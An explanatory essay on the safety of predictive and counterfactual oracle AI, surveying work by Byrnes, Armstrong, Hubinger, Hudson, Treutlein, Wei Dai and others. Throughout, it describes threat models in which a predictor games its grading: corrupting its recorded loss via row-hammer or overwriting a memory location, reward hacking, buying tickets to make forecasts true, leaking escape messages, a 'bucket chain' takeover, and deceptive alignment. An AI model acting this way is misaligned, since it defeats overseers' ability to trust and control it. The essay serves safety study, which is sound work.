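Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguishes prediction from *postdiction* in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021). A prediction is a guess about something that hasn't happened yet, such as who will win tomorrow's game. A postdiction is a guess about something already settled but hidden from the learner, such as the answer at the back of a textbook. The large language model GPT-3 (2020) learned by postdiction, since people had probably written each hidden word years before the model guessed it.

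A guess cannot change text that has already been recorded, so training cannot reward the learner for influencing that text. Erasure gives the same protection because nobody reads the forecast. Byrnes suggests that postdiction may be safer than erasure, because a hidden forecast could still leak and affect the event it predicts, which is impossible if the event has already happened.

Byrnes's earlier essay *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) lists conditions for building a safe oracle this way. Before training starts, the designers choose the data, which parts to hide and the order in which to present it. They stop all learning before anyone asks a question. Users then ask only about worlds without advanced AI, such as how someone there might design a better solar cell.

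The argument for these conditions is that gradient descent adjusts a model so that it would have done better on the item it has just guessed. If the model happened to acquire a strategy for getting easier data, later adjustments would be as likely to remove the strategy as to strengthen it, because the data are already fixed. Byrnes later became less confident in this argument after noticing that a predictor might drift into manipulation through faulty reasoning.

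### Backpropagation or trial and error

Even when the outcome is already settled, the equipment that records the loss is still vulnerable. On some computers, a program that reads certain rows of memory very rapidly can flip bits in neighboring rows, a fault known as *row-hammer*. If a network's calculations happened to trigger this fault, they could corrupt the network's own recorded loss.

In the discussion below *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Byrnes writes *f(θ)* for the loss the designers intended and *F(θ)* for the loss the computer actually records, where *θ* is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The two losses are equal unless running the network disturbs the memory. Trial and error changes the weights, runs the network and keeps any change that lowers *F*, so it would keep a row-hammer trick and improve it. Numerical differentiation, which nudges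 each weight in turn and measures the result, has the same weakness. It is also slow, since a network with a million weights needs 1,000,001 runs for a single adjustment.

Backpropagation, the standard method, calculates the slope of *f* from its formula, using one forward and one backward pass through the network. The formula contains only the intended operations, so its slope doesn't point towards corrupted memory. For example, suppose the forecast is 37%, which the faulty checker from earlier records as perfect. If the bug affects only the recorded loss, backpropagation still finds an average slope of 2(0.37 − 0.50) = −0.26, which moves the forecast up towards 50%. A memory fault could also corrupt the slope, but Byrnes doesn't expect training to select for better versions of such a fault, and calls backpropagation an improvement even if it doesn't completely solve the problem.

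### Secretly acting on a model's expectations

Postdiction can fail even when the data and equipment look sound. Byrnes imagines an algorithm that learns from a stock ticker while people secretly watch its internal predictions. They buy when it predicts that a price will rise, which pushes the price up, but do nothing when it predicts a fall, because they don't like betting against stocks. Its predictions of a fall are often wrong and its predictions of a rise rarely are, so it gradually stops predicting falls.

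Suppose the price rises on 50% of days when nobody interferes and on 80% of days when the watchers buy. They buy whenever the forecast is above 50%. A forecast that starts at 40% rises to about 50% as the data come in, and chance eventually takes it slightly above 50%. The watchers then start buying, the price rises on 80% of days, and refitting raises the forecast to 80%. Pessimistic forecasts don't cause selling, so nothing pulls it back down.

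Each price was already fixed when the algorithm learned from it, but the algorithm's earlier expectations had helped to set that price. Postdiction therefore protects a predictor only if the whole record is independent of its earlier predictions.

Byrnes offers three remedies. People can wait to use the model until it has permanently stopped learning. They can look at its predictions but keep any decisions they make from affecting its data. Or they can tell it what they saw and did, so that it can learn that the price rose because they bought. A model with this information may still draw the wrong conclusions early in training, but Byrnes regards that as an ordinary error for a model that has learned little.

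### What old records leave open

The venue's old records avoid the stock-ticker problem, because no forecasts existed when those concerts took place. But in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein object that such records contain no case in which the model's answer changed the outcome. The records therefore don't determine whether the model will forecast the real world, where people read its answer, or a world without its answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that the records also contain no case in which an answer should have changed the outcome but didn't, so training gives no incentive in either direction.

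Three rules that a network might learn would all fit the old records equally well:

| Rule | Forecast for old concerts | Forecast for a live concert | Expected loss on old records | Expected loss if erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast the world without the answer | 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Forecast the real world honestly | 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| Give the answer with the best expected score | 50% | 80% | 0.25 | 0.34 |

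More old records would not help, because the rules make the same predictions on all of them. Which rule the network learns depends on its design and the details of training.

Erasure separates the rules because it tests them on live concerts, which the oracle cannot distinguish from concerts whose forecasts fans will read. In the erased rounds, a network that answers 60% or 80% has a higher loss than one that answers 50%, so training corrects it. However, the loss for 60% is only slightly higher (0.26 rather than 0.25), and the venue would need about 400 erased concerts for that difference to reach twice its standard error.

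Hudson and Treutlein see some reason to hope that training on records would at least produce an honest forecaster. Every forecaster has to estimate the probabilities, but one that maximizes its score must also calculate what to report. On old records this extra calculation doesn't improve the score, because a proper scoring rule already makes the honest report the best one. If training favors simpler networks, it is therefore less likely to produce the rule that answers 80%. This argument doesn't help to choose between 50% and 60%, which are honest answers about different worlds.

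Training on records also can't distinguish an oracle that aims to be accurate when it makes a forecast from one that aims for its forecasts to turn out accurate. The second has a reason to help an earlier forecast come true when it gets the chance. The records contain no such chances, so both kinds would do equally well in training.

### Two properties that can come apart

Hudson and Treutlein call an oracle *consequence-blind* if, when choosing its answer, it ignores every link between that choice and the state of the world. They call an oracle *counterfactual* if its answers describe a world in which it has no influence. Armstrong's version, in which the answer stays hidden, is a special case of a counterfactual oracle.

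An oracle can be counterfactual without being consequence-blind. Hudson and Treutlein compare such an oracle to a person asked whether Harry Potter or Superman would win a fight. The question is about a fictional world, but the person may choose the answer their friends will like best. Similarly, an oracle asked about unread forecasts could still distort its answers so that users ask it easier questions in future.

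The reverse is also possible. An oracle could have an accurate model of the real world, including the computer in the venue's basement that prints forecasts, but not know that it *is* that computer. To forecast ticket sales, it works out what the computer will print, which means working out what that computer expects the computer to print, and so on. If this process settles down, it ends at the self-confirming forecast of 60%. The oracle is forecasting the real world without knowing that its own forecast affects the outcome. It reaches a fixed point without choosing one for a purpose, which Hudson and Treutlein consider worrying but possibly safer than a deliberate choice.

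They also describe how the oracle could stop this regress by assuming that a much simpler program prints the forecasts. If that program always printed 50%, the oracle would answer 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 56%, with no equation to solve. Someone would still have to choose the simpler program, and the forecast would depend on that choice.

Hudson and Treutlein equate consequence-blindness with a *lonely causal decision theory*. A causal decision theory considers only what a choice causes, not what it reveals about similar systems elsewhere. A lonely one also ignores effects that pass through other agents. Since a forecast affects the world only through those who read it, this leaves no effects to consider. On their account, a counterfactual oracle is safer than a factual one exactly to the extent that it is consequence-blind. They know of no training method that makes complete blindness more likely.

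### Choosing the world with a prompt

If old records don't determine which world a model will forecast, users could try to specify that world in the prompt. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, 2023) proposes this for language models. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the process that turns events into training text, from people writing things down to programs collecting and filtering web pages. A prompt is evidence that the camera recorded certain words. The model infers what kind of world would have produced them, then predicts what the camera would record next.

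The researchers gave GPT-3.5 two versions of a title. For "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model generated a statement that no single solution exists. When they labeled the same title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, it generated text announcing a full solution. The label changed which documents were likely, but a document that claims to have a solution may not contain one. Users can only specify what the camera would see, so the model has to infer the facts behind it. A prompt that includes the log entry "forecast not published" therefore restricts the prediction to worlds in which such an entry exists, and in some of them the log may be wrong.

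To avoid self-confirming answers, Hubinger and colleagues consider asking only about the past. Users could limit their questions to the period between the last training document and the model's completion, when the model could not yet have influenced anything. They could also describe an alternative past in which nobody had built powerful AI. This would allow questions about much longer periods, but the model would have to disregard what it had learned about the actual past. With either approach, the model could still take its own existence as given and predict events that lead to it.

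Asking about the future is harder, because a model's training data contains no documents from the future. GPT-3.5 often classified a newspaper article as authentic when its date was before 2022 and as inauthentic when the researchers gave it a later date, though it sometimes classified an article dated 2100 as authentic again. The researchers suggested training models on texts in chronological order, or attaching a genuine date and web address to every text.

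More recent AI forecasters are far better at ordinary questions about the future but have remained weak on conditional ones. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reported that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" Experts in the article expected gradual improvement but thought AI was still behind the best human forecasters on such questions. Every question to a counterfactual oracle is conditional, since it asks what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

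### What reinforcement learning leaves of the predictor

The proposal also assumes that the model is still a predictor, but leading language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned from text. Hubinger and colleagues thought it plausible but uncertain that a model trained on human ratings is still a predictor, only conditioned on different evidence. They cite a mathematical result that when training penalizes moving away from the base model, the best policy multiplies the base model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. This resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies each prior probability by a factor that measures how well the evidence fits.

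The earlier example of flattery shows how little this guarantees. Training raised the chance of a flattering answer from one in a thousand to about 96%. A pure predictor would reach the same figure if it received evidence 22,000 times more likely to accompany flattery than honesty. The trained model may therefore still be a predictor that predicts a flatterer's words. The mathematics describes only the model's outputs, and a network could produce those outputs without working like a predictor inside.

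Forecasting systems are now good enough for these questions to matter in practice. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The best of these systems combine several language models with searches for current information, so they are far from bare next-word predictors.

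### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Some developers also train language models specifically to forecast. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that reinforcement learning rewards whole attempts at a question, so it can change how a model searches and reasons as well as what it answers.

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on 5,120 questions about events that had already happened. All the events took place after the model's original training data ended, and the model saw only news from before each question's cut-off date. It attempted each question four times, reasoning its way to a probability each time. A separate model that could see later news determined what had happened, and the logarithmic scoring rule set the reward. Averaged over many questions, this reward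 favors the same forecasts as ordinary likelihood training, but the researchers stress that the method is "not simply supervised likelihood training", because it adjusts the reasoning by comparing sampled attempts.

Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained a model in a similar way on about 10,000 questions, with a reward based on squared error. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues also let the model search the web during training, and filtered out pages that might reveal the answer. In all three projects the developers already knew the outcomes and the model didn't, so the training was postdiction.

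*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained on real predictions instead. Each evening the system asked three small models about 500 events due the next day and stored their forecasts. The following evening it looked up the results and calculated the rewards. It discarded the questions for which it couldn't find an answer, about 36% on average.

| Project | Training questions | Outcomes | Result of training |
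|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues | 5,120 | Settled | Squared error on 293 human-written questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179 |
| Thinking Machines | About 10,000 | Settled | Score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, where always saying 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight 100 |
| Afifi and colleagues | 2,113 | Settled | Gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies fell from 0.185 to 0.128 |
| Han and colleagues | 500 a day for 8 days | Still open | Accuracy and calibration generally improved from day to day |

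The model that Afifi and colleagues trained narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.5, with a squared error of 0.254 against 0.256. Both did slightly worse than answering 50% to everything, which would have scored 0.25. The market prices that the researchers withheld from the models scored 0.189.

Reinforcement learning on questions that are already settled cannot reward these models for steering events. The models of Han and colleagues forecast events that are still open, but if nobody acts on a stored forecast, it is much like an erased answer.

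Publishing the forecasts during training would remove this protection, though the outcome would depend on which forecasts the training compares. All four projects used *group relative policy optimization*, which samples several forecasts for the same question and makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the model gives 78% and 82% for one concert and the venue publishes 82%. The chance of a sell-out is then 68.8%, so 78% has the lower expected loss, as it would if the venue published 78%. Because both forecasts are scored on the same audience's behavior, such comparisons lower the forecast until it reaches about 60%. A method that compared concerts with different published forecasts would lead to 80%.

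The reward can also go wrong when forecasts have no influence. *AlphaBet* (2026) warns that a proper scoring rule does not guarantee honest forecasts once reinforcement learning has processed the scores. In its original form, the group method divides the differences in score by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 20% chance of happening and the model makes two forecasts, 0% and 20%. The honest forecast of 20% has the lower expected squared error, 0.16 against 0.20. But with only two forecasts, the division makes every win count equally, whatever its margin, and 0% wins whenever the event doesn't happen, which is 80% of the time. Training then pushes the model towards 0%. Turtel and colleagues and Mantic avoided this by leaving out the division.

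Training on settled outcomes removes the incentive to influence events, but a model may still have an incentive to exploit the grading. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to judge which of two research ideas would work better. Pure reinforcement learning consistently led to incomplete reasoning and *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly, so the researchers had to begin with supervised training on examples of reasoning.

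### When the records contain AI's own work

Postdiction relies on records that earlier predictions didn't shape, and such records are becoming harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues already saw signs of this in text. GPT-3.5 finished an article on the future of AI by adding that an AI writer had written it. (Its additional training might also have encouraged the remark.)

They expected the problem to grow with the amount and quality of AI writing. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game of chess must have come from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, suppose AI writes one essay in ten, and one in twenty AI essays is outstanding, compared with one in a thousand human essays. AI then accounts for 0.005/(0.005 + 0.0009), or about 85%, of the outstanding essays, so a model prompted for outstanding work would mostly be predicting what another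 AI would write, including any manipulation it predicts from that AI.

Forecasts can also change the events that later models learn from. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) argues that this happens whenever predictions concern people, and *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) describes the same loop in language models that learn from data their earlier versions helped produce. In October 2026, The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reported that some of Mantic's customers already use its forecasts when trading. Mantic's co-founder Toby Shevlane thought this was probably having a small effect on markets. The effect will vary with the subject, since a share price can respond to a forecast within minutes, but no forecast can change the highest temperature in Dallas, which is the subject of one *FutureWorld* question.

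Prediction markets provide another route. When Afifi and colleagues let their models see market prices, all the models' scores moved close to the market's. The Straits Times describes these markets as increasingly full of AI traders, so a model that learns to follow the price may be learning to follow other models.

If the venue mixed records from before and after it began publishing forecasts, it would repeat the earlier error of pooling read and unread forecasts. Adding the published forecasts to the records, as in Byrnes's last remedy, would let the model distinguish the two periods. But its answer for a concert without a forecast would then come entirely from the older records, whose audiences become less like today's each year. Occasionally erasing a forecast would give the venue new records of concerts without one.

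## Leaks, repeated questions and several oracles

Records of concerts without a forecast are only as reliable as the method used to hide the forecast. Both versions of the counterfactual oracle assume that an erased answer has no effect on the outcome. This assumption can fail if a hidden forecast leaks, the venue asks for it again, or another company's oracle publishes a similar number.

### When a hidden answer gets out

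Most obviously, a forecast can leak if a technician opens the store and tells a friend. Other leaks need no access to the store. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that a prediction can influence its own outcome if other AIs predict that prediction. For example, a ticket reseller with a copy of the venue's model could ask it about tonight's concert and use the answer to set prices. The draw would hide the venue's forecast from fans, but the reseller's prices would still reflect the same number.

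To see how much this matters, take a second concert, which sells out 60% of the time when fans see no forecast and with probability 0.36 + 0.4*p* when they see a forecast of *p*. Suppose one hidden forecast in ten leaks to the fans. The chance of a sell-out in erased rounds is then

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × (0.36 + 0.4p) = 0.576 + 0.04p.

A predictor that fits its forecast to these rounds settles at 0.576/0.96, or 0.600. The leak doesn't change this answer because 60% also happens to be this concert's self-confirming forecast. For the earlier concert, which sells out half the time without a forecast, the same leak would move the fitted answer from 0.500 to 0.506. A score maximizer reports 0.604 for the second concert. Its error is still the readers' sensitivity times the forecast's distance from 50%, but the sensitivity has fallen from 0.4 to 0.04.

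So a small leak does little harm to either system if people react smoothly. It also doesn't bring back the bank's three self-confirming forecasts. The depositors' reaction changes at most about 1.25 times as much as the forecast does, so there is only one self-confirming forecast unless at least four in five hidden forecasts leak.

The two versions behave differently when one answer has a much larger effect than the others. Suppose a leaked forecast of 100% causes a rush that guarantees the concert will sell out, while any other forecast leaves the chance at 60%. The honest forecast of 60% has an expected squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 100% has no error if it leaks and an average error of 0.4 if it doesn't, so with a leak probability of *λ* its expected error is 0.4(1 − *λ*). That is below 0.24 only if *λ* is above 40%, so a score maximizer gives the honest forecast until *λ* passes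 40%, then switches to 100%. The fitted predictor ends up at 60% wherever it starts, unless every forecast leaks.

A larger payoff lowers that threshold. In an erased round of the 2017 design, the oracle is still waiting for its reward, so an escape message that leaks then could free it in time to change the reward. With the earlier numbers, an honest answer earns 0.8 and the escape message earns 0.1 if only the checker sees it. If a freed oracle can give itself a reward of *W*, the message pays when

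λ > (0.8 − 0.1)/(W − 0.1).

If *W* is 1, the highest normal reward, the leak probability has to exceed 78%. If the freed oracle could record a reward of 1,000, a leak probability of 0.07% would be enough. Designers of the reward version therefore have to limit both leaks and the largest reward the system can record. *W* doesn't appear in the fitted predictor's corrections, so a larger reward for escaping doesn't push its training towards the message.

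### Asking again

Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid a user whose forecast was erased from asking again, even if the second question goes to a different oracle. The first oracle gets the most reward by reporting 𝔼[F | *E₁*], the average outcome when its own answer is erased (*E₁*). The user wants 𝔼[F | *E₁*, *E₂*], the average when the second answer is erased too (*E₂*).

In the original concert example, the concert has a 50% chance of selling out when fans see no forecast. If the first oracle's answer is erased, the manager now asks a second oracle, whose answer has its own one-in-ten chance of erasure. If that answer is erased too, the manager gives up. The second oracle is graded only when nobody sees a forecast, so it answers 50%. If the venue publishes that answer, the concert sells out 56% of the time. The first oracle's correct answer is therefore 0.9 × 0.56 + 0.1 × 0.50, or 55.4%. If the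 manager is willing to ask three oracles in turn, the first one's answer becomes 57.9%. If the manager keeps asking until a forecast arrives, the first oracle answers 60%, the same as with no erasure.

People can also repeat a question without noticing. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* predicts that operators will reword a question or break it into parts, and warns that logical connections between answers can reveal a hidden one. If the venue hides the chance of a sell-out but publishes the expected number of empty seats, fans can estimate the hidden forecast.

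One solution is to let a single draw cover a whole batch of questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the reward for *m* questions as

R = I_E · (S(F₁, o₁) + S(F₂, o₂) + … + S(F_m, o_m)).

Nobody reads the answers in an erased round, so no answer can affect the outcome of another question. The oracle therefore gets the highest total score by answering each question honestly. But the venue has to think of all its related questions in advance, including the one about empty seats.

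A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested having the oracle assume that people will ignore all its future answers too, so that asking again would be harmless. Armstrong replied that the oracle would be describing a world in which the user asks many times and gets nothing, which is very unlikely and would probably make the user behave strangely. With an erasure probability of one in ten, six erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts. A perfect reasoner could work out what such a user would do, but a system that learns from records would have almost no examples of this. Armstrong thought it better to discourage repeated questions.

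That requires discipline from people who have just lost an answer they wanted. One sample question in Armstrong's 2019 contest is what Google's share price will be in a month. Under its terms, if the draw hides the answer, the programmers will not put the question to any oracle for a month.

### Several oracles at once

A company can stop its own staff from asking a question again, but it can't stop its competitors. Suppose two forecasting firms each run a counterfactual oracle on the company with a base profit of 6, and each firm makes its own random draw. When the first firm's prediction is hidden, people still read the second firm's. If they react to it as they would to a single published prediction, the profit is 4.2 (0.7 × 6) plus 0.6 times the second firm's prediction.

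If the second firm publishes 6, the first firm's profit in erased rounds is 7.8, so its oracle learns to answer 7.8. The second firm's profit in erased rounds is then 8.88. The next correction gives 9.528, and the answers continue to climb towards 10.5, the self-confirming prediction. Each oracle correctly predicts what happens when only its own answer is hidden. Sometimes both firms erase their predictions in the same round, but if each erases one prediction in a hundred, this lowers the final answer only to about 10.4.

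Removing the utility function doesn't help here. Neither oracle's hidden answer affects the profit used to score it, so a score maximizer and a fitted predictor reach 10.5 by the same steps. Neither firm would notice a problem in its own data, because at 10.5 both oracles predict their erased rounds almost perfectly.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* illustrates this problem with OpenAI and DeepMind each asking its own oracle about semiconductor prices. It adds that the problem can arise without rounds of training, since each oracle could work out what the other will say. If each oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, a single oracle answers 6. With two, each expects the other to be the only oracle and to answer 6, so both answer 7.8. Three oracles answer 8.88, and four answer 9.528. As more firms use counterfactual oracles, the answers move further from the prediction for a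 world with no oracles.

A commenter on *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles* imagined a much worse pair of consistent answers. One oracle predicts share prices and the other predicts crop yields, each by simulating the world without itself. Both sets of numbers encode the same hostile AI program, which people extract and run. The program then manipulates markets and farms so that the prices and yields encode its own code. Each forecast is correct about the world without that oracle, because the other oracle's numbers would have been enough to release the program. Neither oracle has to optimize anything or coordinate with the other, so making them care only about the present question wouldn't prevent this. But such numbers, like the profit figure that spells out advice, would be hard to reach by small corrections.

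Oracles can also interact across time. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, Armstrong awarded $150 to a participant who found a flaw later called the "bucket chain". Suppose users ask an oracle to predict the message they would write a week from now if its answer stayed hidden. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message itself, and the oracle would show the users that message today. If they followed its instructions and built the AI sooner, the takeover might fall within the week covered by an earlier oracle, which could pass the message back again. In the discussion, Wei Dai noted that this works only if the hostile AI is willing to sacrifice something in its own world to gain power in a different one, where people did read the answer.

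The participant who found the flaw accepted a partial remedy, which is to stop using all oracles for *N* days whenever the draw hides the answer to an *N*-day question. A message could then go back only one step. Users would buy "erasure insurance" to compensate their clients for the silence. The remedy extends the ban on asking again to every question, which can mean long periods without oracles. A firm that asks one 30-day question a day and erases one answer in a hundred would be unable to use its oracles about 23% of the time, or 75% of the time if it erased one in ten.

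### Choosing a different counterfactual

The firms could instead use a *shared draw*, which hides all their predictions at once. Both oracles would then learn from rounds in which nobody reads either answer, and both would predict a profit of 6. A shared draw is easy to arrange within one organization. One contest entry uses it to check an oracle's confidence, by having a second oracle predict the first one's score and discarding the first oracle's forecast if the predicted score is too low.

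Coordination between competitors is much harder, because a single firm that stays out and keeps publishing would affect everyone's erased rounds. It also isn't clear who would have to join. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* notes that many existing systems make predictions, that some of these have been self-fulfilling, as in the flash crash, and that people can inflate an asset bubble without any machine. If every forecast disappeared at the same time, traders might also react to the absence of forecasts.

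The oracles could also predict a world in which none of them exists. If only one oracle is missing from that world, its users will want a replacement and may build one, which starts the regress again. So it has to be a world in which nobody can build an oracle, and that may be too different from ours to be useful. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* suggests that people in a world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, but they wouldn't produce good policies for delaying dangerous AI. A commenter proposed a milder version, in which oracles exist but some law of nature prevents anyone from reading them, so people would have no reason to build a second one. Neither world occurs, though, so no random draw can supply training examples from it.

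A third option is to replace the hidden answer with the output of a much simpler program, such as one that always gives the same number. Readers then have something to read and less reason to look elsewhere. Armstrong's simulated counterfactual oracle worked like this, with 0 as the stand-in. Training examples are easy to produce, but the correct answer depends on the stand-in, as it did when a simple program printed the concert forecasts. For the company, the correct answer is 7.2 if the stand-in always predicts 5, and 10.2 if it always predicts 10. This option also requires misleading readers in every erased round, because they will treat the number as a blank page if they know it is a stand-in. With several firms, all the stand-ins have to appear at the same time, so they need a shared draw too.

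The commenter who imagined the crop forecasts suggested editing the simulation. The oracle would search its model of the world for every computation with the same logical structure as its own, including other oracles' attempts to predict it. It would then delete the outputs of all those computations. The commenter compared this to simulating a world where anyone who computes the millionth digit of pi gets 7, so that 7 also appears in the mathematics books there. The commenter argued that this rule would make any number of oracles safe, but admitted that it might be hard to define formally what counts as a computation. If the rule missed a competitor's oracle because it was written differently, the firms would still have their original problem.

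Only the shared draw and the stand-in describe events that can happen, so a plain sequence predictor can learn only those two from experience. The other options require a system that can reason correctly about worlds it has no records of.

### Which questions suit an unread answer

Even if the answer is perfectly hidden and there are no competing oracles, it describes a world in which nobody read it. Armstrong acknowledged in the contest post that such an answer might not mean anything real to its users, since it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit", though whether that matters depends on the question.

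For some questions, the two worlds give the same answer. One contest entry asks whether an earthquake of a certain size will strike a certain area, an event that no forecast can cause or prevent. Another asks for a proof of a hard theorem, which a simple program then checks. A valid proof is valid whether or not anyone reads it. (Reading it might still carry a risk, because, as another participant pointed out, a correct proof can hide a message in unnecessary steps.)

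For other questions, as with the pre-eclampsia score, users want to know what would happen if nobody read the answer, because they intend to change that outcome. Wei Dai proposed asking which crimes will happen if nobody sees the answer, so that the police can prevent them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes the general point that we want predictions about future risks to be self-negating. A self-confirming forecast would be useless here, since it could list only the crimes that happen despite the warning.

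Dai also noticed that such an oracle can't learn to predict a crime or disaster that destroys the oracle or its checker, because those rounds leave no grade to train on. Suppose someone attacks the system in 10% of rounds and 70% of the attacks succeed. Of every 100 rounds, 93 leave a record, and three of those show a failed attack. The trained oracle would give about a 3% chance of a failed attack and no chance of a successful one. Dai suggested treating any forecast of a failed attack as a warning of an attack that might well succeed.

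Armstrong thought the best entries for the counterfactual oracle used it to speed up difficult human work, by asking what people would have produced if they had done it themselves. Dai, who won the prize, suggested asking for the best posts that will appear on an AI safety forum over some future period. In erased rounds, researchers write the posts as usual, and a program measures how closely the oracle's versions match them. In the other rounds, people read the oracle's versions and so get the ideas early. Reading them changes what the researchers write next, but a good argument is still good even though the oracle predicted it on the assumption that nobody would read its answer.

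Another prize-winning entry would let the person who writes the answer in an erased round ask the oracle smaller questions. People would then be reading oracle answers during rounds that are supposed to exclude those answers. Hiding the smaller answers too would restore the original counterfactual, but someone would have to answer every question by hand. If each question leads to ten smaller ones, and this repeats for three levels, there would be 1,111 questions to answer.

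Questions about what to do need more care, because somebody has to take the action in the erased rounds. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle's answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment when that answer is erased. In the contest post, Armstrong wanted to choose among a million AI safety projects. After an erasure, the funders would commit to picking two teams at random, paying both for a year and comparing the results. The oracle would name the team it predicted would do best against the others.

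This example favors the sequence predictor. If the checker can grade the oracle's choice only when the random draw includes the team it chose, about one erased round in 500,000 gives feedback, far too few for a system that has to learn. A sequence predictor could forecast the results of whichever two teams are drawn, and so learn from every erased round. The funders could then ask it about each team and make the choice themselves.

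A counterfactual oracle's answer misleads users who need to know what will happen after they read it. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10%, 80% or 90% would make that figure come true, though 80% is unstable. Suppose the chance would be 50% if nobody heard a forecast. If people's reactions vary smoothly with the announced figure and no other figures are self-confirming, announcing 50% discourages investors and lowers the chance below 50%. The oracle's answer of 50% would therefore overstate the founder's actual chance. A forecast of Google's share price has the same problem if it becomes public, but much less so if only one small investor reads it and trades discreetly.

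A predicted comparison often stays correct after it is published, even when publication makes the predicted numbers wrong. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question *top answer preserving* if its best answer stays the same after people hear that answer. One example is which of the 26 companies will earn the most. Asking which beach will be the least crowded on Sunday doesn't qualify, because naming a beach could draw a crowd there.

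The ban allows users to ask again after publishing a forecast, and this sometimes gets them closer to a prediction for the world where people have read the oracle's answer. In one contest entry, users would predict a political debate, use the prediction to prepare a candidate, then ask for a new prediction, and repeat until the candidate wins consistently or an erasure interrupts the process. The concert venue could similarly publish the first forecast of 50%, then ask what will happen if the second answer stays hidden. The second answer is 56%, the actual chance of a sell-out now that fans have read the first, and it remains correct as long as the venue keeps it in the office.

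## How a predictor could come to pursue goals nobody gave it

The argument that a counterfactual oracle needs no utility function depends on training producing a network that only reports the probability it has found. Developers choose the loss and the data, but they don't write the network's calculations, which could come to include a goal. In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai lists several dangers that hiding the answers doesn't remove, and objects to Armstrong and O'Rorke calling their designs "both safe and useful". Some of these dangers require a network that plans, while others could affect a predictor that reasons correctly from its data.

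### Lowering the error or lowering the record

Alex Turner objects that a physical system grades the oracle. This objection matters most if the trained network can interfere with that system. Suppose that the concert venue's checker has the bug that records a perfect score for a forecast of 37%, and that a security hole would let the network buy all the unsold tickets.

| What the network tries to lower | Ordinary training | It knows about the bug | It can buy tickets |
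|---|---|---|---|
| True error, taking sales as given | Says 50% | Says 50% | Says 50% |
| True error, by any means | Says 50% | Says 50% | Buys the tickets, says 100% |
| Recorded error, by any means | Says 50% | Says 37% | Buys the tickets, says 100% |

In ordinary training, all three networks have an expected loss of 0.25 and receive the same corrections, so developers can't tell from the forecasts which one they have. Dai wanted the "rather unnatural" goal in the first row.

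Dai returned to the problem in the discussion below Abram Demski's *Partial Agency*, an essay on why learning systems often ignore some of their effects. Dai suggested that a network might acquire a goal about the memory location that stores its loss. It would give good answers to a wide range of questions until it understood the computer well enough to overwrite that location. One commenter would be very surprised to see this, because evolution produced animals that avoid pain, which is simple to detect, rather than animals that try to spread their DNA, which would require a complicated model of the world. The commenter thought a goal about one memory location in one computer was more like the goal of spreading DNA. Dai answered that simpler goals would do less well on varied questions, so enough further training might still produce the complicated one.

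Another commenter described how a network that starts out aiming for accurate answers could drift to a different goal. As it learns more about itself, it discovers that a certain memory location holds the correct answer to each question. Accurate answers always match what is stored there, so the network's goal gradually shifts to predicting the contents of that location. Mistakes in the records would make this more likely. If the ticketing software logs every concert with a late cancellation as unsold, a network that predicts the log has a lower loss than one that predicts the truth.

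Both versions of the oracle face this problem because both need a checker during training. The problem would be worse for the reward version, because it would be trained by trial and error.

### Would a predictor learn to plan?

A network that searches isn't necessarily dangerous. In *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, Steven Byrnes describes one that compares several ways of processing its data by some internal standard and uses the one that scores highest. If the standard is a poor guide to accuracy, the network predicts poorly until gradient descent corrects it. Byrnes regards this as a lack of ability rather than a safety problem.

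Byrnes thinks the danger comes from "4th-wall-breaking" processing, in which an algorithm performs a step because of the step's expected effects outside the algorithm. Other steps would happen for the same reasons even if the computer were running under encryption in a sealed bunker at the bottom of the ocean. A concert forecaster breaks the fourth wall if it tries to buy tickets, but not if it looks up last year's sales. Byrnes argues that doing a little of this processing doesn't lower the loss of a network guessing settled outcomes, so gradient descent wouldn't reinforce it. Byrnes calls this a hunch, and notes that people who suspect they live in a simulation sometimes try to influence whoever runs it, though nothing in their lives trained them to.

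Evan Hubinger disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*. He was worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model does well in training because it expects this to help it pursue a different goal later. Training wouldn't have to reward deception step by step. A deceptive model could appear because it was the simplest one that did well.

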